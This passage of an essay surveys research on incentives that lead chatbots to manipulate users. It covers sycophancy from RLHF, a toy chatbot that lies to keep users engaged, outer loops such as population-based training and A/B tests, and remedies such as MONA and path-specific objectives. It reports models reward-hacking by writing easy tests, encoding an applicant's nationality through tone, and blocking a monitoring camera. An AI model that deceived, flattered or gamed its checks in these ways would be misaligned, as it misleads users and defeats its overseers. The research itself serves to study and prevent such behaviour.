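The chatbot's lies cancel everything the user would have gained from an honest chatbot. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not reduce her payoff, which is true when the comparison is with a silent chatbot.

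Users' own sense of how they are doing can partly protect them. If that sense is right 60% of the time, the chatbot can lie to at most one in six users in a good state and still convince those who feel fine. If users instead believed every report, the chatbot could tell all 100 that they were in a bad state. All of them would engage, and their average payoff would fall to 0.1.

The game contains no habits, return visits or changes of taste. A reward for one more message is enough to create an incentive to lie, so cutting the horizon to a single step would not remove that incentive.

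### Ratings that come after the answer

Ordinary RLHF rewards a rater's approval instead of further engagement, but the rater reads the answer before judging it. That leaves time for the answer to influence the judgement:

response → rater's beliefs and mood → rating

Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to an objective they call final reward, which scores everything from the point of view of the person at the end. Their example of Bob shows how much this matters, even over one step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories before asking for his score, the man who answers is already a conspiracy theorist:

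| When Bob gives his score | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 10 | −100 |
| After the action | 10 | 100 |

Both rows have a horizon of one step. The best action changes only because a different Bob is doing the scoring.

According to Carroll and colleagues, RLHF may therefore teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The horizon is already as short as it can be, so a developer can't fix this by shortening it, but could give raters time and evidence to check an answer before they score it. Comparing two answers side by side may also help, since a rater can use each to spot weaknesses in the other. A user who presses thumbs up in the middle of a conversation usually has neither safeguard.

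### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how an AI's agreement affects people and how people rate it. They first tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

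The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with one of two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4o, but one was told to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other was told to treat them as the opposite.

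The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the agreeing chatbot than with the critical one:

| Outcome | First imagined-dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

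The researchers also read messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. In the second imagined-dispute study, telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not significantly change how much the reply affected their judgement of the dispute.

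A developer who rewarded either the quality rating or people's intention to return would favour the agreeing chatbot, so waiting for return visits might not correct the mistake. The people giving the ratings had also just become more convinced that they were right. That change may have led them to rate the chatbot more highly, but people may simply enjoy agreement, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

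"Dependence" in the title refers to a single question about whether people would use the chatbot again. Intending to return doesn't show that someone would find the chatbot hard to give up. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot, which was instructed to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Many people would avoid it even if they didn't particularly like flattery.

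### Disempowering conversations and their ratings

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. The researchers had Claude models screen and label 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

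The most common severe type was potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three types appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, apparently sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

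Disempowerment potential is not a measure of dependence, because Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They labelled reliance separately and found that conversations showing more of it were also more likely to have disempowerment potential.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. The team then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

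| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, any type | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a judgement that wasn't her own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against her values | Well below average |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret, which was often among the signs of the last two harms. Some users wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they saw no reason to complain.

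A longer horizon reveals a harm only if the user eventually notices it or changes her behaviour because of it. If she sends her manager an email that Claude wrote and regrets it two days later, a reward that includes her later ratings can reflect that regret. But if Claude convinces her that her colleagues are plotting against her, she may be just as grateful months later, and her ratings may never reflect the harm.

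The ratings are limited evidence about training. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People who choose to leave a rating may also differ from other users.

Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (also called a reward model in RLHF) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model scored them. Choosing the top-scoring response from increasingly large sets did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

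This is evidence that one-step training need not push a model towards disempowering people. A developer who trains the reward model on more than raw approval can avoid much of that pressure. But the preference model did little to discourage disempowering answers either, and the model that labelled the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

### Dependence without an incentive

Even if answers had no effect on the people rating them, a user could become dependent on a chatbot with a one-step reward. Suppose the chatbot can either write her email for her, which she rates 9, or help her write it herself, which she rates 7. The one-step reward favours writing it for her every time. If each email it writes for her makes her 1% less likely to try the next one alone, then after 90 emails she will try writing alone only about 40% as often as she did at the start.

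This decline is a side effect in Everitt and colleagues' terms, as were the preference shifts the myopic recommender caused in the 2022 simulation.

Removing the incentive to make users dependent still helps. Suppose the chatbot could add to its answer that a user would probably have got the tone wrong by herself, and that this remark wouldn't change her rating. Training on a one-step reward would not reinforce the remark, but training on a reward for 90 days of visits would if the remark made her come back more often. With the short horizon, training reinforces only the dependence that comes with answers she likes, though that may still be a lot because people often like having things done for them.

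A short horizon also doesn't help someone who is already dependent. In the example of Bob, a myopic system never turns him into a conspiracy theorist if he scores its actions beforehand, but if he is already one, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories because he wants them. Similarly, a user who has come to rely on finished emails may rate help with her own drafts even lower than she once did, and so get more finished emails.

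Developers could easily miss such effects. Anderson and colleagues point out that a model can look well aligned in tests of single conversations while many small nudges add up to harm. A company that trains only on immediate ratings would still need to follow its users for months to find out whether they were becoming dependent.

### What a short horizon costs

The limits that protect Bob also stop the AI personal trainer from helping Diana. A myopic trainer never nudges her to exercise while she is tired, even though she would be glad of it later. Carroll and colleagues list this loss of capability as one of the main drawbacks of myopic objectives.

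A short horizon can also make ordinary help worse. Suppose the user asks for an email to her manager without saying what the argument was about. The chatbot can write a generic email and then a revised one, and she rates each 6. Or it can first ask what happened, which mildly annoys her and gets a 4, and then write an email that she rates 9. Asking first earns 13 over two turns and the generic email earns 12, but a reward that counts only the first turn favours the generic email.

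A developer can solve this problem by counting everything in the same conversation toward the reward, but not whether the user returns the next day. This gives the model more time to manipulate the user within a conversation, but it avoids rewarding habits that take weeks to form.

Such a reward still misses benefits that appear after the conversation. Anderson and colleagues list several, including less regret, better self-control and steady progress towards a goal.

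The loss is smaller when the rater can foresee the benefit. A user might give the clarifying question an 8 because she realizes it will lead to a better email, and then a one-step reward would favour asking. MONA, a training method that limits each step's credit to an immediate reward, relies on this kind of foresight from an overseer, so it can preserve only the later benefits that the overseer can predict.

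## How model selection and A/B tests restore a long horizon

A developer who rewards each response only for its immediate rating still restores the long horizon by basing launch decisions on return visits. An outer loop is any process that chooses among trained models or settings by their measured results, and the inner loop is the training inside it.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

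In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike use three terms to describe how an incentive relates to a learner:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance.
- It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

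Suppose a company judges its chatbot by how often users visit over three months. Making a user doubt the emails she writes herself would raise that number, which creates an incentive to do it. The incentive stays hidden from a model that learns only from today's ratings, but the company may reveal it by starting to choose among models based on visits, even if the reward stays the same.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner may also fail to pursue one that has been revealed. The researchers therefore built tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these tasks unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

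### A game against one's past self

The main unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma. At each step the learner either defects or cooperates, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2, whatever the learner did last time, but lowers the next reward by 1. Always defecting therefore earns −1/2 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. A learner with a discount factor of 0 counts only the current reward, so it should defect.

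The names are a little misleading, because cooperation is the failure here. A supposedly myopic learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to get more later, as a chatbot does when it gets a user hooked.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0 passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), a common method for tuning a model's settings, as an outer loop. PBT trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In this test, it ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though the inner loop still had a discount factor of 0.

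A little arithmetic shows why. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability p earns, on average:

p/2 − 1/2

If p is 0.2, this is −0.4, and if p is 0.8, it is −0.1. The inner loop accounts only for the 1/2 lost with each act of cooperation, so it lowers p in every learner. PBT compares whole learners, and those that cooperate more tend to score higher, so it replaces the others with copies of them. Larger populations contain more unusually cooperative learners to copy, and shorter intervals make copying more frequent. Krueger and colleagues found that both made failure more common.

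The same happened in a prediction task. The learner had to guess two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best guess for both was 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them increased its average squared error by at least 0.25 but made the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners with ordinary training did not make this trade, but those trained using PBT with a large population often did.

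### Selection without a longer view

Surprisingly, PBT could also produce cooperation when the interval was a single step, so that it compared learners on nothing but their latest reward. The paper explains this with five learners that all cooperate until one of them, A, switches to defecting. It works through the first two steps, and the rest of this table follows from the rewards above:

| Step | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of each of the other three | What PBT does |
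|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Copies A over B, so both defect |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Copies B over A, which changes nothing |
| 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over A |
| 4 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over A, which changes nothing |
| 5 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over B |

From step 6, all five learners cooperate again. A defector does well for one step but lowers its own next reward, and then falls behind learners that have been cooperating all along. PBT selects for cooperation here without looking ahead, because a learner cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago.

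To separate this effect from that of a longer horizon, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximize its total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

Correlation can also cause problems without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 keeps an average of the immediate rewards that followed each action, and usually takes the action with the higher average. In three of the five runs in the paper's main text, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

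Suppose each action matches the previous one with probability w. The averages then come to:

Defect: 1/2 − w

Cooperate: w − 1

If the previous action is as random as a coin toss, w is 1/2 and defecting looks better, with an average reward of 0 compared with −1/2 for cooperating. The more often the learner repeats its previous action, the higher w is. Once w is above 3/4, cooperating looks better, even though defecting would have earned more on every step.

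This failure occurred in only 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, and it depended on how the researchers set up the start. They gave the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings could still make the same kind of mistake. If the current version flatters everyone, most of its flattering replies go to people who have already had weeks of flattery. Their high ratings may partly reflect how those weeks changed them, but training attributes the ratings to the latest reply. Asking the same user to compare two replies to the same message avoids this error, because the user's history is the same for both.

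### Selecting news recommenders for accuracy

The researchers also built a small simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network predicts which type of article a visitor will click on and puts an article at the top. Seeing it there increases the visitor's interest in that topic. It also changes how often users of her type come back, depending on how much they like the top article.

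The recommender's ordinary training only rewards predicting the current click. Population-based training (PBT) ran 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the user population, and copied the most accurate of them every ten steps. A recommender can become more accurate by learning what people like, by making their interests more predictable, or by driving away people it predicts badly.

Over 20 trials, PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

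PBT increased drift only when recommenders were more than about 60% accurate. Below that level, recommenders trained with PBT changed users less than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that PBT reveals. This is plausible, though drift itself makes prediction easier, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of skill. If they are right, a developer could test a selection process on weak models, find nothing wrong, and run into the problem only after the models improved.

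In the simulation, both groups of recommenders had the same inner training and started with the same users, so selecting the best performers was enough to produce more drift. The simulation can't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers programmed the simulated readers to change, and they call it an extremely crude representation of reality. The results also held only when the audience started out fairly evenly mixed and its makeup could change faster than people's interests.

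### Moving learners between environments

The paper proposes a remedy called context swapping, in which the developer trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in immediate reward, but the extra reward of 1 goes to whichever learner takes its place. Cooperating therefore raises other learners' scores, so PBT stops favouring learners that cooperate.

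In most tests, context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen in ordinary training. With an interval of one step, groups of only ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

Swapping didn't work in the news simulation. With PBT, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users drifted, and without PBT, it mainly made learning harder. The researchers believe the copies had grown too different. All copies of the prisoner's dilemma have the same rules, so a learner can move between them without disruption. But one recommender's readers may have become sports fans while another's follow politics, and the best recommendation for one audience may be wrong for the other.

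A chatbot company could try something similar by randomly assigning each user a different candidate model every day. If one candidate left a user anxious about her emails on Monday, her Tuesday visit would count toward a different candidate's results, so making her anxious would give the first candidate no advantage in the comparison.

Daily rotation has several problems. Users would probably dislike a chatbot whose manner changed every morning. A candidate that taught someone to write better emails would also lose credit for that. Rotation doesn't prevent cliffhangers that keep someone talking for another ten minutes. Users who had spent months with different chatbots might also differ as much as the simulated news audiences, in which case rotation could fail for the same reason.

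### A/B tests as an outer loop

Chatbot companies run an outer loop whenever they choose which model to release. OpenAI did this when it chose HH, the version behind the sycophantic update. The results in HH's favour included users' daily returns. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, often combining many small training changes in one update.

Suppose a company tries changes more or less at random and releases only those that raise retention. Features that bring people back will accumulate from one release to the next, much as useful mutations do in evolution, whatever the developers meant each change to do. An update intended to improve the chatbot's maths may also make it a little warmer or slower to end a conversation, and the company uses the A/B test to accept or reject the update as a whole.

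An outer loop has one advantage over training in finding behavior that hooks users, because an A/B test compares whole models and doesn't have to assign credit to individual replies. If a slight tendency runs through all of a model's replies for a month, its combined effect shows up in the total.

The comparison with PBT is imperfect, though. PBT copies a learner's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so whatever made it successful carries over exactly. OpenAI says each update involves new post-training, starting from a base model. If the next update starts from the base model again, it reuses the training recipe but not the previous model's parameters. A reward signal that made people come back would carry over as part of the recipe, but a lucky quirk of one training run might be lost.

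### How far a few tests can push a model

The strongest objection to this argument is that A/B tests supply very little information. A test used only to decide whether to release an update supplies one bit. Picking the best of four candidates supplies two bits, and picking the best of sixteen supplies four. Twenty releases with four candidates each add up to 40 bits, whereas the reward model for InstructGPT learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. On this view, A/B tests can have had little effect so far on how chatbots behave.

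The bit count is correct, but it leaves out how much the candidates differ. If one candidate flatters people and another doesn't, a single bit is enough to determine which one millions of people will use. Small differences can also add up over repeated rounds of selection, as they do when a farmer breeds from the best animals every year.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula from animal breeding to study AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score better. It gives the average true advantage of the best-scoring candidate over a typical one:

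gain = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, e is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and κ (kappa) depends on the number of candidates. κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

As an invented example, suppose that about half of users are still active after 30 days, and that candidates differ in their true effect on this figure with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A typical candidate keeps as many users as the current model, and each release builds fully on the last. The gains in retention, in percentage points, would be:

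| Users testing each candidate | Best of 4, one release | Best of 4, after 20 releases | Best of 16, after 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 0.07 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 62,500 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| No measurement error | 0.21 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, twenty releases would take about four years.

Retention can rise because a model is more useful or because it hooks people more strongly. Suppose a candidate's effect on retention is the sum of these two parts, and that they are unrelated. Differences in usefulness have a standard deviation of 0.16 points and differences in hooking have a standard deviation of 0.12, which together give the 0.2 used above. Selection improves each part in proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation, so hooking accounts for 0.0144/0.04, or 36%, of the gain. In the middle row, with four candidates, that is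 about 1 point of the 2.9. Each release changes the model only slightly, but after twenty releases, its tendency to hook people is nearly nine standard deviations above the average for the first batch of candidates.

Hooking's share of the gain could easily be larger. Making a chatbot more useful is hard, and candidates from the same team may be almost equally useful. If differences in usefulness had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the total gain would be smaller and hooking would account for 85% of it. Using fewer test users wouldn't improve the balance, because measurement error slows gains in usefulness and hooking equally.

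These figures are probably too high for a real company, because they assume a typical candidate is as good as the current model. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and found that the first rewrite often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the instructions they would replace. If the average candidate in the example lowered retention by 0.1 points, releasing the best of four each time would raise retention by less than 1 point over twenty releases, instead of 2.9. A company may also run out of easy ways to bring people back, or undo earlier gains when it changes something else.

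If the company added up the measured gains from its A/B tests, it would also overestimate how much the tests had changed its product, because the best-scoring candidate is often one that got lucky. With 62,500 users per candidate, the winner would appear to be 0.29 points better than the average candidate when it was really 0.15 points better. When Hu and Tang selected rewrites using only 16 test questions, the winner's true advantage over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

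On balance, the objection is stronger against the claim that A/B tests have already made chatbots manipulative than against the worry that they could. Whether they do depends a lot on how many candidate models a company tests, how much the candidates differ, and how much weight the company gives to return visits relative to everything else. Companies publish very little about any of these.

### What a myopic development process would require

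For users' later behaviour to have no influence on a chatbot, shortening the horizon of its training reward would be only one step. All of the following would have to be short-sighted too:

- **The choice of reward.** Meta rewarded hearts immediately, but chose them partly because they were correlated with retention.
- **Whoever gives the score.** An overseer's foresight, which *MONA* (2025) builds into the immediate reward, can be useful, but if the overseer is a model that predicts return visits, that reward has a long horizon.
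- **Repeated retraining.** For recommenders that retrain on their own results, Carroll and colleagues suggest taking the effective horizon to be the longest one in any metric they optimize. A chatbot that chose each reply by its predicted effect on retention would be in the same position.
- **The training data.** If the same users return after living with an earlier version, their ratings carry its effects, and the Q-learning error becomes possible.
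- **The choice of settings and versions.** Engineers who compare learning rates, system prompts or saved versions of a model by later use are running an outer loop by hand.
- **Launch decisions.** An A/B test brings in whatever horizon its measures have, from the next day's visits to a subscription renewal.
- **Staff targets.** A goal for daily users gives people a reason to look for changes that raise the number, even if no automated process uses it.
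- **The model's own reasoning.** *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that myopic training might produce a model that thinks only about the present, but doesn't guarantee it.

Companies that lose their users tend to close, while their competitors carry on. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes bankruptcy as a slow outer loop that trains and constrains the faster processes inside it. No developer can shorten this loop's horizon, and few people would want a company that ignored what happened to its users after a conversation ended. Developers can more realistically aim to find out where users' later behaviour enters the development process, and to avoid launching a model on the strength of return visits when other evidence suggests that it is making people dependent.

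## Training objectives that withhold credit for changing the user

Users' later behaviour can enter a chatbot's development at many points, and a developer may not be able to keep it out. Some researchers have therefore tried to change what earns credit. With a shift penalty or a path-specific objective, a developer can still reward what users do months later, but the system gains less, or nothing, from results it gets by changing users. MONA instead leaves later results out of the reward and relies on an overseer to predict where the system's actions will lead.

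### Penalizing shifts in preference

In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-horizon recommender pulled users' preferences from around 130° to around 270°, where users were easier to please. The paper's remedy is to train the recommender on a weighted sum of the three scores that the researchers had used to judge it, instead of on engagement alone:

credit = E(now) + ν₁E(start) + ν₂E(natural)

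The three terms score the item a user picks by her current preferences, her initial preferences and her natural preferences, which are those she would have had under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. Carroll and colleagues call her initial and natural preferences "safe", meaning that a recommender that stays close to them is unlikely to do much damage, even if they aren't ideal.

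Adding these terms amounts to penalizing drift away from the safe preferences. Subtracting a third of the gap between E(now) and E(start), and a third of the gap between E(now) and E(natural), from E(now) gives a third of the sum above with both weights set to 1.

Suppose a user's preferences start at 130° and drift to 270°, where she picks an item. Under random recommendations they would have been at 80°, which we call her natural preferences. The item scores 1 by her current preferences, −0.77 by her initial ones and −0.98 by her natural ones, for a total of −0.75. If she had stayed at 130° and picked an item there, the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64, so the recommender no longer gains by moving her.

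With equal weights, the simulation gave these results:

| Recommender | Engagement by preferences at the time | Sum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |

The penalized long-horizon recommender scored 66% higher than the ordinary myopic one. A high score was expected, since the researchers had trained it to maximize this sum, but users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to where they had started and to where they would have drifted under random recommendations. Adding the penalty also made the long horizon do better than the short one, rather than worse, because the recommender could now plan ahead to stay near the safe preferences.

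Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

A real platform can't look up E(start) or E(natural), so it needs a model of its users. The researchers also trained a recommender entirely on the neural network they had built to predict preference shifts. On the original simulated users, it scored 15.52, almost as much as the recommender trained directly on those users. The network assumes a rule for how people choose. When the researchers made that rule less accurate, the network predicted recorded choices less well, so a platform could use prediction errors to find a better rule.

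A chatbot company could estimate part of this without a model by asking new users and people randomly assigned to a waiting list to rate replies the chatbot gave to long-time users. The new users' ratings would stand in for E(start) and the waitlisted people's ratings for E(natural), though raters may not understand why a reply suited someone else.

The penalty also applies to changes that users welcome, such as a new love of opera. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a system that tries to stop people's preferences from changing, so they add these scores to ordinary engagement instead of using them alone.

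### Crediting only some of the paths

A developer can also avoid rewarding a system for what it achieves by changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the system's surroundings into a robust part and a delicate part. They call something delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it by deliberate pressure, as with a person's political beliefs. The system gets credit for what its action achieves through the robust part, but none for what it achieves by altering the delicate part.

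Let Z(a) be how the delicate part develops after an action a, and let d be a default action. The two objectives are then:

Ordinary: U(a, Z(a))

Path-specific: U(a, Z(d))

U is the expected total reward. In the path-specific version, the action has all its usual effects except that the delicate part develops as if the system had taken the default action. One special case is Carey and colleagues' idea of rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

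Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. A robot trained with an ordinary objective pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific objective calculates the robot's reward as if the person were still on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it still responds to changes that have already happened.

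The same calculation removes the incentive to choose "hook" over "serve" in the earlier example. Serving earns five visits a week, while hooking earns three until the user loses confidence in her own emails and seven afterwards. If the developer treats her confidence as delicate and calculates her visits as if she had kept it, hooking earns only 3H visits over H weeks, which is less than the 5H from serving for any H.

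To calculate this credit, the developer has to estimate Z(d). The paper suggests three ways:

- Simulate how the user would develop under a policy the developer trusts.
- Use a rule for how people like her usually change.
- Assume that she stays as she is now, which is reasonable if little would change anyway.

### Why the change can still happen

Removing the incentive makes the system indifferent to the user's confidence, so it can still lower that confidence as a side effect. In another earlier example, the user gives a finished email a 9 and help with writing her own a 7. Her rating of today's email doesn't depend on losing her confidence later, so the path-specific objective still counts the full 9. The chatbot keeps writing her emails, and she gets out of practice.

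Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter influences from many directions. A skill that fades without practice is much less stable, so the method protects better against manipulation than against the gradual loss of an ability.

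Some side effects are also correlated with reward. If the content that most interests someone would radicalize her, a recommender will do so simply by showing it to her.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had increased drift in users' interests. They treated interests as delicate but loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender could legitimately earn loyalty through good service. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they calculated each one's score as if it had not changed users' interests. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping also slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

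None of the methods stopped the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat.

The experiment is encouraging for retention measures because it separates loyalty that comes from good service from loyalty that comes from changed tastes. But the researchers could calculate the difference only because they had written the rules of the simulation. A company can't give a user a chatbot that undermines her confidence while her confidence develops as it would have with a chatbot that doesn't, so beyond a single step no experiment can measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions. The company would also have to draw a correct causal diagram, observe at least part of her psychological state, and decide what counts as delicate. If it counted her writing skill as delicate, it would withhold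 credit for improving that skill as well as for weakening it.

### Foresight from an overseer

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", avoids modelling how the user develops. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. At each step the system learns to choose the action with the highest value of:

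immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help the whole task succeed. Rewards from later steps never count towards the current step. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

*MONA* uses the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that this objective leaves no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still leaves an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval. A chatbot would therefore gain by talking a user into approving now, though not by making her easier to please next month.

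The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, each with a loophole:

| Task | Loophole | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then a program that passes them | Write tests that are too easy | High scores on its own tests, poor ones on hidden tests | Lower scores on its own tests, better ones on hidden tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Used the loophole | Did not |
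| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two | Used the loophole | Did not |

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, performed the first two tasks. Both methods used the same rewards in these tasks, but only MONA kept the second step's reward from influencing the first step. The difference in results therefore comes from MONA's shorter horizon.

The loan task used invented data in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, but cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances warmly for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, and then based its decision on the tone. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as the permitted information allowed.

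The protection depends on where approval comes from. In one variation, a frozen copy of the model finished the task from each summary, and the result served as approval. The hidden signals came back because a summary with the right tone led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision. MONA's designers therefore recommend that overseers judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turns out. If a chatbot's overseer learns which replies brought users back and approves similar ones, this could restore the incentive MONA was meant to remove.

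### Later tests of MONA

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports results for the box task from data the original team released. A neural network with ordinary training used the loophole in 91.5% of attempts. A network trained with MONA and near-ideal approval used it in 0% of attempts and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best version never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since a system that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have made the system competent or taught it to cheat.

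Approval doesn't have to be precise, however. The original team also added random errors to it and let the system look several steps ahead to make up for them. In Filan's (2025) interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said of these results that a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 steps could be long enough for the system to do the task but too short for it to find the loophole, even with noisy approval. Poorer approval narrowed this range. Lindner worries more about systematic bias, because random errors are unlikely to repeatedly favour the first step of a harmful plan.

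### Could the user be the overseer?

Lindner told Filan that RLHF "is basically MONA already", since people rate single responses and use some foresight when they do. A chatbot company could make that foresight more explicit by asking users whether they expect an answer to still seem helpful in a month. The user with the difficult manager is in some ways well placed to judge, because she knows her manager and whether she wants to become a better writer or only to get through the spring.

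But she also reads the answer before she judges it, so flattery and persuasion can still sway her rating. *MONA* states that the method can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its approval in a single step. Her bias towards answers that agree with her is also systematic, so averaging ratings from many similar users won't cancel it.

Another weakness is that an overseer may foresee a good result without recognizing that it comes about in a bad way. In a thought experiment from the interview, an AI that designs chemicals makes one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer foresees that it will make him feel good and a little woozy, and that he will then give the AI a thumbs up. He takes that future thumbs up as a good sign and approves the chemical now. He would not have approved it on these grounds if he hadn't foreseen the thumbs up, or if he had recognized that a thumbs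 up obtained by intoxicating him is worthless. Lindner accepts the logic but doubts that overseers will often be in this position.

Chatbot users may quite often foresee that they will value a chatbot later without foreseeing why. In March, a user can easily imagine that by June she will open the app every day and be grateful for it. It is harder for her to imagine that she will be grateful because she no longer trusts her own writing. If she approves of replies because she expects them to lead to grateful daily use, her approval gives the chatbot credit now for the later reward.

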